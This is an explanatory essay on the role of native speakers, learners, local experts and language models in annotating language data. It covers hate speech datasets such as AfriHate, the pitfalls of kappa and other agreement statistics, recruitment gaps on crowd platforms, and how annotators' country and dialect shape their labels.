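# Native Speakers, Local Experts and Affected Communities in Language Data Annotation, and Whether Their Participation Builds Trust

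## How language data is labelled, and what is claimed for local annotators

Language data annotation means attaching labels, corrections or judgements to text or speech so that developers can use them to train or test a computer system. The annotators who do this work may be paid workers, volunteers, experts or members of a community. They mark, for example, whether a review is favourable, a translation is faithful or a post threatens someone. Much of this work goes to whoever is available on an online labour platform. Many researchers argue that it should go to people who speak the language well, have local knowledge and are affected by the system, and some argue that these people should also help design the task.

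Native speakers, local experts and members of affected communities are not always the same people. A native speaker learned the language in early childhood, while a fluent speaker uses it with ease and may have learned it at any age. A local expert, such as a journalist or nurse in the region, has working knowledge of a place and a subject. An affected community is the people whose language a system processes or whose lives its outputs affect, whether or not they use the system.

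### One post, from keyword to gold label

*AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) presents hate speech datasets in 15 African languages and describes the steps in enough detail to follow a single post through them. For example, a tweet in Hausa, a language of northern Nigeria and Niger, might call another user *aboki*, which means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south of the country.

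The team first had to choose labels for such a tweet, and settled on three: hate, abusive or offensive, and neutral. Annotators also record the target of a hateful tweet, such as ethnicity, politics or religion. Researchers have no common definition of hate speech. Some require danger to a disadvantaged group, others an intention to promote hatred, and others dehumanising language, so a tweet's label depends partly on which definition is chosen.

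Twitter's data interface supported only two of the languages, Amharic and Tigrinya, so the team collected tweets in most of the others by searching by keyword, location and user handle. Native speakers supplied lists of hateful and controversial words, and social media influencers asked their followers to send in more through an anonymous form. In a pilot round, most of the Hausa tweets turned out to be neutral, because words like *aboki* mean different things in different regions. To get enough hateful and abusive examples, the team had annotators first pick out likely ones from a separate pool.

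The AfriHate team trained native speakers as annotators and gave them written guidelines, and a "language lead" for each language controlled quality. Three people labelled all 6,644 tweets in the Hausa set and marked some of the words that had decided their choices. Suppose two of them read *aboki* as "friend" and choose neutral, while the third chooses abusive. The team checks how often the annotators agree across the dataset, then takes a majority vote. Neutral becomes the gold label, which later users of the data treat as correct. The gold label omits the third annotator's reading, but the team also published the individual labels.

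Majority voting needs a rule for ties, and the rule is a policy choice. In five of the AfriHate languages, four annotators sometimes split two against two, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that "hate" then took priority over the other labels. Researchers more worried about silencing people than about missing abuse could have resolved these ties the other way, and the released dataset would then have had different labels.

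Finally, the team divides the tweets into sets, which for Hausa contain 4,566 tweets for training, 1,029 for tuning and 1,049 for testing. A classifier trained on our tweet learns that *aboki* can be harmless. If the tweet is in the test set instead, it becomes part of a benchmark, a fixed set of items used to compare systems, and any system that answers "abusive" is marked wrong, whatever the writer meant. On the Hausa hate label, a small model that the team trained on the Hausa data scored 80 out of 100 on a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms. GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, scored 41 with twenty examples in its prompt. Both scores measure how well a system matched the gold labels of a very small group of people.

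### Where human labels still enter language models

Large language models now do much of what such classifiers did, but developers still use people's labels at several points in building them. Before training, developers filter text from the web, partly with software that guesses which language a page is in. *Low-Resource, High-Impact* (Artemova, Burchell and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in which speakers of under-served languages labelled web text to test such software. The AfriHate team had to build its own software because existing tools did poorly on African social media posts, which mix languages and scripts.

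After a model's first round of training, developers can fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples. *CULTUREMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 375 papers and found that fine-tuning was by far the most common training method for bringing a model closer to a particular culture. Developers also collect preference ratings, in which people pick the better of several answers. Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Opus 4.8 lists "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" as work the company obtains through data work platforms, according to a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' policies.

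Benchmarks also still rely on human judgement. *SemEval-2026 Task 9* (Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on detecting polarised posts in 22 languages, in which 67 teams were ranked by how well they matched human gold labels. In *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of bias in the economic advice that models give in India, people checked the translations into Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English.

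Increasingly, though, a model writes the label and a person approves it. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found this shift across the field. It also found that workers tend to confirm a plausible suggestion because disagreeing takes more effort. If a model labels the *aboki* tweet "abusive", a hurried annotator may well approve it.

James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to measuring agreement, notes that model judges have been at least as consistent as humans on several aspects of text quality. Consistency alone is therefore a weak argument for keeping human annotators, local or otherwise. A better argument would have to show that they have knowledge the model lacks or a claim to be heard.

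### What agreement measures

Inter-annotator agreement is how often annotators give the same label, usually with a correction for chance. The correction matters because two people who both choose "neutral" nearly all the time will match often without reading anything. Cohen's kappa, the standard statistic for two annotators, is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

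Chance agreement is the rate at which two annotators would match if each kept their own proportion of every label but assigned the labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two annotators.

Nkemelu, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts*, whose team labelled Facebook posts from Myanmar, give a case that shows where the formula misbehaves. Two annotators read the same 100 posts. One marks none as hateful and the other marks one. They agree on 99 posts, so observed agreement is 0.99. For chance agreement, multiply their rates for each label and add: 1.00 × 0.99 for "not hateful", plus 0 × 0.01 for "hateful", which is also 0.99. The top of the fraction is zero, and so is kappa. Small changes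 to the example show how much depends on how common the label is:

| What the two annotators mark as hateful | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; one post | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| One post each, the same one | 100% | 98.02% | 1 |
| One post each, different ones | 98% | 98.02% | −0.01 |
| 50 posts; the same 50 and one more | 99% | 50% | 0.98 |

The first two rows differ by only one label, but that is enough to move kappa all the way from 0 to 1. The first and last rows have the same raw agreement but nearly opposite kappa scores.

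Harmful posts are usually rare, so raw agreement can be misleading in real projects. Annotators in the Myanmar project labelled fewer than 4% of posts as hate speech. At that rate, someone who marked every post "not hateful" without reading it would agree with a perfect annotator on more than 96% of posts, and raw agreement would hide the negligence. Kappa would expose it by falling to zero, but it would also fall to zero for a conscientious annotator who missed the only hateful post in a batch.

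Some researchers respond by using other statistics. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which reports kappas of 0.000 in batches where one annotator used only the more common label, also reports two other measures. *RupeeBias* replaces Cohen's kappa with a version that depends only on observed agreement and the number of categories. With two categories, that version equals twice the observed agreement, minus one, which would give the annotators in the first row 0.98. AfriHate's scores, which range from 0.46 for Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 for Kinyarwanda and Zulu, come from a statistic of the same family, so they aren't directly comparable with Cohen's kappas from other projects.

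The substitution is reasonable when the common answer is the one that matters, as when nearly every translation really is acceptable. It suits hate speech less well, because the purpose there is to find the few hateful posts. In the first row, the two annotators agreed on none of the posts that either had flagged, and a reader given only a score of 0.98 would not know this. To judge whether annotators can recognise a rare harm, a reader needs their agreement on the flagged posts alone, and enough of those posts for the figure to be meaningful.

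A high agreement score, even on a common label, does not show that the label is right. Agreement shows that annotators apply a scheme consistently (reliability), but showing that the scheme captures what it is supposed to (validity) takes separate evidence. James points out that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement. If three annotators from southern Nigeria all read *aboki* as an insult, they would agree perfectly on a friendly northern tweet that used the word, but they would mislabel it.

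Project managers can also create false agreement unintentionally. The polarisation dataset behind the 2026 competition, which Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues (2025) describe in *POLAR*, used only crowd workers who reached a Fleiss' kappa of at least 0.8 in pilot rounds. This screening removes careless workers, but it may also remove someone who reads a phrase differently for a good reason. Munir and colleagues add that workers who fear losing pay give the answer they think the client wants.

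Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. In the polarisation data, agreement ranges from 0.10 for German and 0.13 for Burmese to 0.83 for Khmer, and Urdu has 0.29 by one version of kappa and 0.70 by another. Naseem and colleagues suggest that a low figure can reflect political and cultural complexity rather than error. That may be right, but poor training or a badly translated guideline would produce the same figure, and distinguishing these causes requires examining the individual disagreements.

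### Why the platforms have few speakers of many languages

Muhammad and colleagues trained their own annotators for AfriHate because they found too few African-language annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, two marketplaces that researchers commonly use to hire people for small online tasks. Most of these languages are low-resource, meaning that little digital text, speech or labelled data exists for building systems in them. Some are still widely spoken, such as Hausa, which has tens of millions of speakers.

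Eligibility explains part of the gap. Prolific accepts participants based on where they live, and most live in OECD countries, which are largely rich. Its main list includes no African countries. Five (Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Malawi and Morocco) are on a second list of places with small participant pools, and neither list includes Nigeria, Ethiopia or Myanmar. A Hausa speaker living in London can therefore join, but one in Kano, Nigeria, can do so only if a researcher brings them in through a separate feature.

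The shortage probably perpetuates itself, since clients post few tasks in a language with no workers, which gives speakers little reason to sign up. It affects checking as much as labelling. *A Gamified Evaluation and Recruitment Platform for Low Resource Language Machine Translation* (2025) describes a team that entered a translation competition with a system covering Aragonese, Asturian and Aranese, then admitted that they could not judge whether its output was correct because none of them spoke the languages.

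Crowd platforms reach some languages well. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) recruited 480 native speakers through Prolific, 40 for each language it tested. But Amazon Mechanical Turk, which is older than Prolific, has closed permanently. Its *Closure FAQs* (2026) give the date as 30 September 2026. Before it closed, it had problems even in English. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same short survey of people in the United States on both platforms, and its checks flagged 83.7% of the Mechanical Turk participants as using language models, against 8% on Prolific. The samples were small, at about 50 people each, and the task was a survey rather than annotation, but clients who pay for human judgements may still be getting some produced by language models.

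Projects in low-resource languages therefore tend to recruit through universities, local organisations and personal networks. Where few crd workers were available, the polarisation project used trained community annotators, who had to be native speakers with at least a bachelor's degree. This makes recruitment practical, but it also means that graduates' judgements are used to represent those of other speakers.

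### Four claims

Advocates of local annotators give several reasons at once, and the reasons need different evidence.

The first claim is that local annotators produce better labels, in that they are more often right about what a text means to the people who wrote and read it, or what effect it has on them. The second is that they improve understanding of the problem, because they know which topics are currently dangerous, which categories are missing, and how a finished system might hurt someone. Even good labels do not supply this knowledge, because annotators can only answer the question they are given.

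A third claim concerns legitimacy, which can be perceived or normative. Perceived legitimacy is the degree to which people accept a decision-maker's authority. Surveys can measure this, but they can't settle whether the authority is justified, which is normative legitimacy. The fourth claim is that participation makes people trust the system, meaning that they are willing to rely on it or its makers when they could be let down. Trust is distinct from trustworthiness, which is whether the system or its makers deserve that reliance.

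Labelling posts accurately is separate from understanding the harms residents face and giving them a real say. Suppose a company builds a filter for hateful posts in Hausa and hires careful annotators from Kano, who always label *aboki* correctly. It never asks them what people there are afraid of, so the filter has no category for the coded threats that circulate before elections. Now suppose the company instead holds public meetings where residents name those threats, and gives an elected council a veto over the rules, but hires rushed workers who mislabel a third of the posts.

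Users might or might not trust either filter. They may rely on the first because it seldom makes a visible mistake, even though nobody affected had any control over it. They may refuse to rely on the second because the company ignored their complaints for years before the meetings began. Residents who trust the second filter because they were present when the council approved it are relying on a filter that misjudges one post in three.

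## Native speakers, fluent speakers and learners: who can label what

The annotators from Kano could label *aboki* correctly because they understood Hausa, could read it, and knew how people in northern Nigeria use the word. Dataset builders often replace these three abilities with a single requirement, that annotators be native speakers, as AfriHate and the polarisation project did.

"Native speaker" describes a person's history with a language, and "fluent speaker" describes how well they can use it now. Neither term guarantees that someone is a literate speaker (able to read and write the language) or knows the text's variety (its dialect, regional form or social form). Recruiters can easily ask about an applicant's childhood on a form, but labelling depends on the applicant's abilities.

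### Four hard cases

A heritage speaker grows up with a language at home in a place where most people speak another. A woman in London whose parents spoke Hausa to her from birth is a native speaker by the usual definition, and she can be recruited through Prolific. But she may read Hausa slowly, and she may never have heard an insult that spread in Kano last year. She could probably tell whether a recorded product review was favourable, but a hate speech project would need to test her first.

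A nurse who moved to Kano at twelve, learned Hausa there and has worked in it for thirty years has the opposite profile. A strict native-speaker rule excludes her, though she would probably recognise more of the insults. Some projects do include people like her. *CulturALL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of culturally specific tasks, accepted "near-native" annotators who had lived and studied in the language community for more than five consecutive years. Even a relaxed rule like this is evidently hard to apply. Eleven of the 15 volunteers were native speakers, and the other four were Chinese nationals who had studied Korean, Spanish, English or Japanese for eight to twenty years. Their published profiles mention residence for only two of them, five years in one case and one year in the other.

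A native speaker of Arabic may not be able to label every form of it accurately. Moroccans and Iraqis grow up speaking forms so different that they can struggle to understand each other, but at school they both learn Modern Standard Arabic, which newspapers and officials use. A Moroccan annotator could therefore label an Iraqi news report but might misread an argument between Iraqis on Facebook. A recruiter who asks only for "native Arabic" will miss this problem. *CulturALL*, for example, lists a Moroccan volunteer simply as a native speaker of Arabic.

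Speakers also disagree about where one variety ends and another begins. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers to label the language of web text. The speakers gave two conflicting labels to 2,043 lines, and in 1,218 of these both labels were kinds of Arabic. Many of these conflicts were only between "Arabic" and "Modern Standard Arabic", but 283 were between Standard and Egyptian Arabic.

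Some languages have many fluent speakers who seldom write them. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), a speech recognition project for more than 1,600 languages, reports that native speakers may be uncomfortable with the written form of their language, and that many low-resource languages have no standard spelling. Without a standard, two annotators can spell the same sentence differently and appear to disagree. A fluent speaker who seldom writes the language may be the best judge of what a recording means but a poor choice for transcribing it.

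### Learners against native speakers

Yoo, Putri and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Annotation*, tested whether annotators need to be native speakers at all. They recruited 36 learners of English, Korean and Indonesian at basic, intermediate and advanced levels. The learners worked on four tasks:

- deciding whether a review is positive or negative (sentiment)
- deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (inference)
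- marking the names of people, places and so on (names)
- marking the words in a passage that answer a question (reading)

One group could consult dictionaries, and the other saw a machine translation beside each text. Both groups labelled 120 items per task over six days, in batches of ten. Three native speakers of each language did the same work.

Learners got 7.48 items out of ten right on average, against 8.53 for native speakers, and took 6.7 minutes per batch instead of 4.1. The gap varied by task and level:

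| Task (items right out of ten) | Basic | Intermediate | Advanced | Native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 6.96 | 8.26 | 8.43 | 9.00 |
| Inference | 6.96 | 6.38 | 6.64 | 7.59 |
| Names | 7.98 | 8.48 | 7.75 | 8.99 |
| Reading | 6.56 | 7.88 | 7.71 | 8.51 |

Intermediate learners did about as well as advanced ones, so for texts like these a project may gain little by requiring the highest level. The inference row is odd, because basic learners beat advanced ones and even native speakers matched the gold label only about three times in four. Part of the problem was the task itself, as in one item that paired "People standing at street corner in France" with "Some people are taking a tour of the factory". The gold label was contradiction, but both learners and native speakers chose neutral, since the two sentences could describe different people.

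Majority voting narrowed the gap further. Out of 120 items, native speakers' votes produced 19 wrong labels on average and learners' votes 21.5. But on some tasks the gap was large, and it went in both directions. On Indonesian inference, the native speakers' vote was wrong on 10 items and the learners' pooled vote on 28. On Korean inference, the native speakers did worse, with 38 errors against 21. With only three native speakers per language, one unusual annotator can change many results, so the finding that learners did almost as well as native speakers depends partly on which nine native speakers took part.

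The errors that only learners made are more informative than the averages. One Indonesian question used a phrase that literally means "teachings believed by" but that Indonesians understand as "religion". Every native speaker answered correctly, and every learner got it wrong. The writer of a Korean film review ran "the story is difficult" and "worth watching" together without punctuation. Learners labelled the review negative, while native speakers recognised it as praise.

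Yoo and colleagues also tested whether such errors affect models trained on the labels. They had too few real labels to train on, so they altered the labels in existing datasets to match each group's error rates. Models trained on the learners' version did about as well as models trained on the native speakers' version, and much better than models trained on machine-translated data. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the simulation scattered errors at random within each category, and a model can average out random errors. Real learners repeatedly misread idioms and compressed phrasing, and a model may learn those consistent misreadings.

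Dictionaries helped more than translations in Korean and Indonesian, while translations helped more in English. In Indonesian, the dictionary group averaged 8.14 and the translation group 7.05. The benefit of dictionaries matters for smaller languages, where machine translation tends to be worst.

The case for learners is strongest where native speakers are few or hard to reach. By the team's figures, Irish has about 73,000 people who speak it daily as a first language and more than a million learners. For Sundanese in Indonesia and Jejueo in Korea, the team points to younger people who are less fluent than their elders but easier to reach. But the team removed toxic and controversial items from the experiment, so its results do not extend to hate speech.

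### Marking names in an unknown language

Tsygankova, Marini and colleagues (2021), in *Building Low-Resource NER Models Using Non-Speaker Annotations*, went further and had people with no exposure to a language mark names in it, a task called named entity recognition (NER). Their 30 participants also included fluent speakers of Indonesian, Russian and Hindi for comparison. Each person had an hour of training, a short exercise in English and two and a half hours of labelling. The non-speakers could search the internet but not use a translator, and they saw Russian and Hindi in Latin letters.

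The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which penalize both missed names and false alarms. The first two columns compare people's labels with expert gold labels. The other columns show how well a model found names in new text after training on each kind of data.

| Language | Fluent speakers' labels | Non-speakers' labels | Model from fluent speakers | Model from non-speakers | Model from English data only |
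|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 78.0 | 57.7 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 60.3 |
| Russian | 68.1 | 50.9 | 64.3 | 58.2 | 58.2 |
| Hindi | 82.9 | 42.8 | 61.0 | 53.4 | 54.8 |

The Indonesian models trained on non-speakers' labels performed as well as those trained on speakers' labels, even though the non-speakers' labels were 20 points worse. But the non-speakers had labelled about 38,000 words, compared with the speakers' 19,000. Tsygankova and colleagues defend the imbalance by pointing out that non-speakers are easier to find, which is a fair argument for someone planning a project. Still, the result shows that a larger quantity of labels can make up for lower quality, not that knowing Indonesian is useless.

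The clues that non-speakers relied on explain the pattern. Indonesian and Russian capitalise names, and over 90% of the words that non-speakers marked in those languages had capitals. Hindi has no capital letters, so non-speakers looked for familiar-sounding words in the romanised text, such as *nyuyorka* for New York. They found only a third of the Hindi names, mostly countries or well-known Western names such as Obama and Twitter. A model trained on such labels is likely to be weakest on the names of local politicians and villages, which Hindi readers may care about most.

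Fluency was not enough either. The fluent speakers scored between 68 and 83 against the gold labels, and the team suspects this was due more to a lack of training in the task than to a lack of ability in the language.

### Korean hate speech and a circular score

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-C3MOD*, asked graduate students from Indonesia and Germany to judge whether Korean comments were offensive, the task that the learner study had avoided. These "non-native moderators" read English translations, so the study tests people working without Korean and provides little evidence about fluent second-language speakers.

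In a first trial, two students judged 16 comments chosen because they depended on Korean culture, and each got nine right. Both marked a call to "root out pro-Japanese collaborators" as offensive, but the gold label was "not offensive". Most Koreans condemn the people who served Japan's colonial government. Neither student recognized the reference in a joke about *Gag Concert*, a television comedy that Koreans invoke when real events become absurd.

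The team then built a system in which GPT-4o wrote notes on the cultural background and three copies of the model voted on each comment. The copies agreed on 143 of 171 comments. Three students judged the other 28 with the help of the notes and scored 68%, 82% and 68%. The average Korean annotator scored 89%.

That 89% needs careful interpretation because Park and colleagues measured each worker's accuracy against gold labels that the worker had helped to decide. The comments came from a dataset that Jeong, Oh and colleagues (2022) describe in *KOLD*. Three workers from a Korean crowdsourcing platform, whom Park and colleagues call native speakers, labelled each comment, and their majority vote became the gold label.

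Because the gold label is the majority of three votes between two possible labels, at least two of the three workers match it on every comment, and their combined score is never below two out of three. If all three tossed coins, they would agree on a quarter of the comments and score 100% there. On the other three quarters they would split two to one and score 67%, for an average of 75%. An outsider who tossed a coin would score 50%.

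Comparing the workers with one another gives a fairer estimate, because neither worker's answer helped set the label the other is judged against. Jeong and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.55 on whether a comment is offensive. Alpha corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does. About half the comments were offensive, so chance agreement is close to 50%, and an alpha of 0.55 means two workers gave the same answer about 78% of the time. A Korean annotator who had not voted on a comment would probably match its gold label between 78% and 89% of the time.

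The students averaged 73%, so the gap may be much smaller than it first appears. Park and colleagues point out that the students judged only the comments that had divided the models, from a set already chosen for its cultural difficulty, while the Korean average covers the whole dataset. The gap could also be larger, because the students had explanatory notes and the Korean workers did not. No Korean group judged the same 28 comments under the same conditions, so nobody knows the true difference.

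If the gold label is meant to record what is offensive to Korean readers, then their votes partly define the right answer, and it makes sense that outsiders have to match them. But it is a mistake to count a person's own vote as evidence of that person's accuracy. Projects can avoid this by scoring each annotator against the votes of the others.

### Which tasks tolerate outsiders

People who don't know a language well label it best when the evidence for a label is visible in the text. Recognizing a capital letter, a familiar place name or a line of computer code takes little knowledge of the language. In *CommonLID*, a British English speaker who could read Latin and Arabic scripts resolved many of the conflicting labels, often because the line was plainly English website text that someone had marked by accident.

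Labeling a plain product review requires some knowledge of the language, but an intermediate learner with a dictionary often knows enough. It is less clear who can label inference. Tsygankova and colleagues doubt that non-speakers could do it at all, and learners did it poorly, but native speakers also scored low, which suggests that a project should first fix the instructions.

Labeling is much harder for outsiders when the label depends on something the writer left out because readers would already know it. This is often true of hate speech, irony and political allusion. Supplying the missing facts helps somewhat. When Park and colleagues gave three outsiders notes on 12 comments, their accuracy rose from 22% to 61%, though they still got more than a third wrong. Part of the gain may come from a second look, since they had already judged the same comments without notes.

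Non-native annotators may disagree for reasons other than missed nuance. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) reports low agreement among annotators who marked evaluative language in English, all of them non-native speakers. However, the study had no native group for comparison, and its guidelines were unclear about whether to mark opinions that a writer only implied. Native speakers using the same guidelines might have disagreed too.

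A sensible project could therefore have learners label the straightforward reviews and pass any that depend on slang, allusion or regional usage to native speakers. This saves scarce native speakers' time only if learners notice what they do not understand. The learners who labeled the Korean film review did not, and confidently gave a wrong answer.

### Web text: the 2021 audit and the position now

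Software guesses the language of many of the web texts that language models learn from, without any human reading them. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) checked five large public datasets built this way. They recruited 51 volunteers, together proficient in about 70 languages, who used dictionaries and internet searches for other languages. Someone read about 100 lines from each of 205 language-specific collections and marked whether they were usable.

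Fifteen collections contained no usable text in the sample, and 87 were less than half usable. Much of the "Hawaiian" in one dataset was Twi, a language of Ghana, and the "Zambian Sign Language" in another was English. The developers could miss this because they mostly tested their data on large languages, which also dominate any average over all sentences. In the mC4 dataset, 93% of sentences were correct when larger languages counted for more, but 72% were correct when every language counted equally.

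Kreutzer and colleagues concluded that people need not be proficient in a language to spot serious problems. To check this, they had non-proficient volunteers repeat some of the proficient speakers' work. On one dataset of translations, the two groups agreed 79% of the time on whether a pair was correct, and 66% of the time when choosing among six categories. Agreement on correctness ranged from 64% for Turkish to 96% for Bambara, a language of Mali. Bambara was among the languages with the worst data, so agreement may have been high only because both raters rejected nearly everything.

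The method also had no category for text that was in the right language but unnatural, and volunteers were unsure what to do with a sentence in the wrong dialect. Outsiders are least likely to notice these faults.

Obvious junk is less common in newer datasets, at least in languages that someone has checked. Native or fluent speakers read samples of *HPLT 3.0* (2025), a large multilingual collection, in 23 languages, with an average of 348 documents each, and found little text in the wrong language. The main exceptions were "Bosnian" that was mostly Serbian and "Asturian" that was often Spanish. Both pairs are closely related, so a reader who didn't know the languages could easily miss these errors.

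Older data is still in use, though, and quality remains poor for smaller languages. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a project to build a Yiddish language model, examined the Yiddish part of mC4 and judged 42.2% of the documents to be genuine, high-quality Yiddish. For Lombard, a language of northern Italy, *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (2026) cites two earlier audits that each found only about 12% of the samples correct.

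Language identification software has not solved the problem. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues tested eight common tools against their native speakers' labels, which cover 109 language varieties. Most tools had average F1 scores in the 60s or below on web text, even counting only the languages each tool is supposed to cover. The project also ran into a difficulty that affects every attempt to involve more speakers. It used existing software to find text to label, and for some languages the software found so little that volunteers had almost nothing to do.

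### Language models as substitute annotators

If an intermediate learner can do some of this work, a language model may be able to do it faster. However, *BETA-Labeling for Multilingual Dataset Construction in Low-Resource IR* (2026) notes that most research on models as annotators covers high-resource languages and surface-level tasks. That leaves little evidence on low-resource languages and deeper tasks, where it matters most.

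The widest recent comparison is *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, by Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) at Apple. It tests four models against human annotators who score translations and mark the errors in them. The team measured how well two humans agreed, then replaced one human with a model and measured again. This avoids the circularity in the Korean scores, because no annotator is judged against a standard they helped to set.

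On one public test set they made 44 comparisons, each for one pair of languages and one type of text. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with humans significantly better than humans agreed with each other in 8 comparisons and significantly worse in 20. The other 16 showed no clear difference. For the weakest model, the counts were 3 better and 32 worse. Models did well on translation into Japanese, where two of them agreed with humans better than humans agreed with each other on every type of text. On translation into Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal, humans agreed with each other much better than any model agreed with them.

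The Egyptian Arabic results are relevant to the Moroccan annotator's problem. About 60% of the supposed Egyptian translations were in Modern Standard Arabic. The humans consistently followed the instruction to give zero to a translation in the wrong variety. The models had the same instruction but gave these translations high scores, apparently because the meaning was accurate, and their agreement with the humans fell below zero, which is worse than chance. A developer who relied on the models' scores would conclude that a system produced good Egyptian Arabic when most of its output was in Modern Standard Arabic.

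Language identification shows a similar divide between well-supported languages and the rest. In tests that Ortiz Suarez and colleagues ran on several datasets combined, GPT-5 scored 91.8 and the best specialised tool 93.5 on 76 widely supported languages, but on African languages they scored 66.6 and 90.6. Part of that second gap may arise because the specialised tool learned many smaller languages from Bible translations and was then tested partly on Bible text.

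For hate speech, the results are poor but harder to interpret. Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, tested 17 models on 5,000 Bangla comments. Even some of the larger models had F1 scores below 45 on sensitive categories, and GPT-4o mini scored 42.4 on comments about politicians. Larger models were not reliably better than small ones. But the models had to choose among six overlapping labels, including "harassment", "offensive" and "harmful". One comment demanded that a cricket official be beaten with shoes and thrown out, and the gold label was "violence". A model that answered "harassment" would have been marked wrong even if it had understood the comment. The models were also old by late 2026, since none came out after early 2025, and so was the GPT-4o that did so badly on Hausa in AfriHate.

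Models can nevertheless outperform people who do not know the language. On the 12 Korean comments, GPT-4o scored 67% without notes and 92% with them, well above the students in both conditions. Park and colleagues argue that humans remain better at nuance, because the students' majority vote was right on 75% of the 28 comments where the models disagreed, while the individual models scored between 43% and 61%. That comparison is biased against the models, because when three models disagree about a yes-or-no question, at least one must be wrong, so their average score on such comments cannot exceed 67%. Separate runs of GPT-4o averaged 67% on the same 28, about two fewer correct answers than the students' majority vote.

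The size of a language also doesn't reliably predict how well a model will label it. *Universal NER v2* (2026) gave three models the same guidelines for marking names as its human annotators. The models fell short of human agreement overall, but they did well on a Greek test set and badly on a Czech one, although both languages have plenty of digital text. Better prompts might have helped, and none of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. A project considering a newer model would have to compare the model's labels with speakers' labels in its own language and on its own task.

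Such a comparison can also reveal faulty human annotation. In translations into Hindi and Thai, Almaghout and colleagues found that two rounds of human annotation agreed no better than chance, while Gemini agreed much more with one round than with the other. They take this as a sign that one round was faulty and needs rechecking. For Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, agreement was very low both between the humans and between humans and models, which left no reliable standard for judging either.

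## Why speakers of one language label differently

Two people can understand every word of a text and still disagree about whether it is offensive, polite or true to local life. Researchers have traced such disagreements to the country annotators live in, the variety of the language they speak, and whether they belong to the group a text is about. These sources overlap, since a Black American and a white Australian may differ in all three respects, but they call for different remedies. Most measurements of these disagreements concern hate speech.

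### Five English-speaking countries

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, compared labels from Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. They took 980 posts from an existing dataset that mostly reflects North America. For each of the other four countries, they added 150 posts from Reddit and YouTube, found using hateful keywords that local people suggested. The 1,061 annotators labelled posts as hate or not hate, each for the country where they lived and were a national. Every post received five votes per country, and the majority became that country's label.

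Labels from all five countries matched on only 56.2% of the posts. Labels from pairs of countries matched on 78.8% of the posts on average, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

Much of this disagreement would arise between any two small panels. Lee and colleagues tested this by repeatedly drawing two random panels of five, regardless of nationality, from the 25 people who had labelled each post. These panels agreed on about 81% of posts, only two percentage points more than the average pair of countries. Nationality made more difference for the pairs that agreed least and most. Singapore and South Africa agreed seven points less often than the random panels, and Australia and Britain nearly three points more often.

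People within a country disagreed too. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.46 among the Americans to 0.34 among the Singaporeans. About 45% of the labels were "hate", so at these alphas two Americans gave the same answer roughly 73% of the time, and two Singaporeans roughly 68%. When people in a country disagree this much, a vote of five is unstable, which also lowers that country's agreement with others. Singapore and South Africa had the lowest internal agreement, so some of the gap between them may be noise. The Singaporeans were also recruited from a different platform from everyone else, which may have contributed. But noise can't explain everything, since in eight of the ten pairs of countries, one called significantly more posts hateful than the other.

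Some labels differ because annotators know different things. One post was a joke about trees in Harlem that is recognisably racist only to readers who know that Harlem is a historically Black part of New York. It was labelled as hate in four countries but not in South Africa. A short explanatory note might have changed the South African votes, but it would do less to resolve most of the other disagreements. Lee and colleagues examined 400 of the 692 posts whose labels differed between countries, and attributed 44.3% of the disagreements to ambiguity, especially sarcasm, and 37.5% to subjectivity, such as strong opinions on a divisive issue.

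This matters for any model that applies one standard of hate speech to all English text. GPT-4, in a version from late 2023, matched the American labels on 80.6% of posts and the Singaporean labels on 74.7%. The gap persisted on posts where a country's own annotators were unanimous (95.3% for the American labels and 87.1% for the Singaporean ones), so disagreement among Singaporeans does not explain it. When asked specifically whether a post was hateful in Singapore, GPT-4 matched slightly fewer of the Singaporean labels, 73.3%. Newer models may adapt better, but to find out, a developer who releases an English filter in several countries would need to test it separately in each one.

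### African American English

The best-known case of disagreement over a language variety comes from the United States and concerns African American English, which is common among African Americans, though not all of them use it and some other people do. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two Twitter datasets that crowd workers had labelled for offensive and abusive language, and used software to estimate each tweet's dialect from its words. Tweets in African American English were more likely to be labelled offensive or abusive.

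Classifiers trained on the data exaggerated the pattern. Among tweets that the crowd workers had considered inoffensive, one classifier flagged 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, against 9.0% of those in English more typical of white users. On the other dataset, the corresponding rates for "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%.

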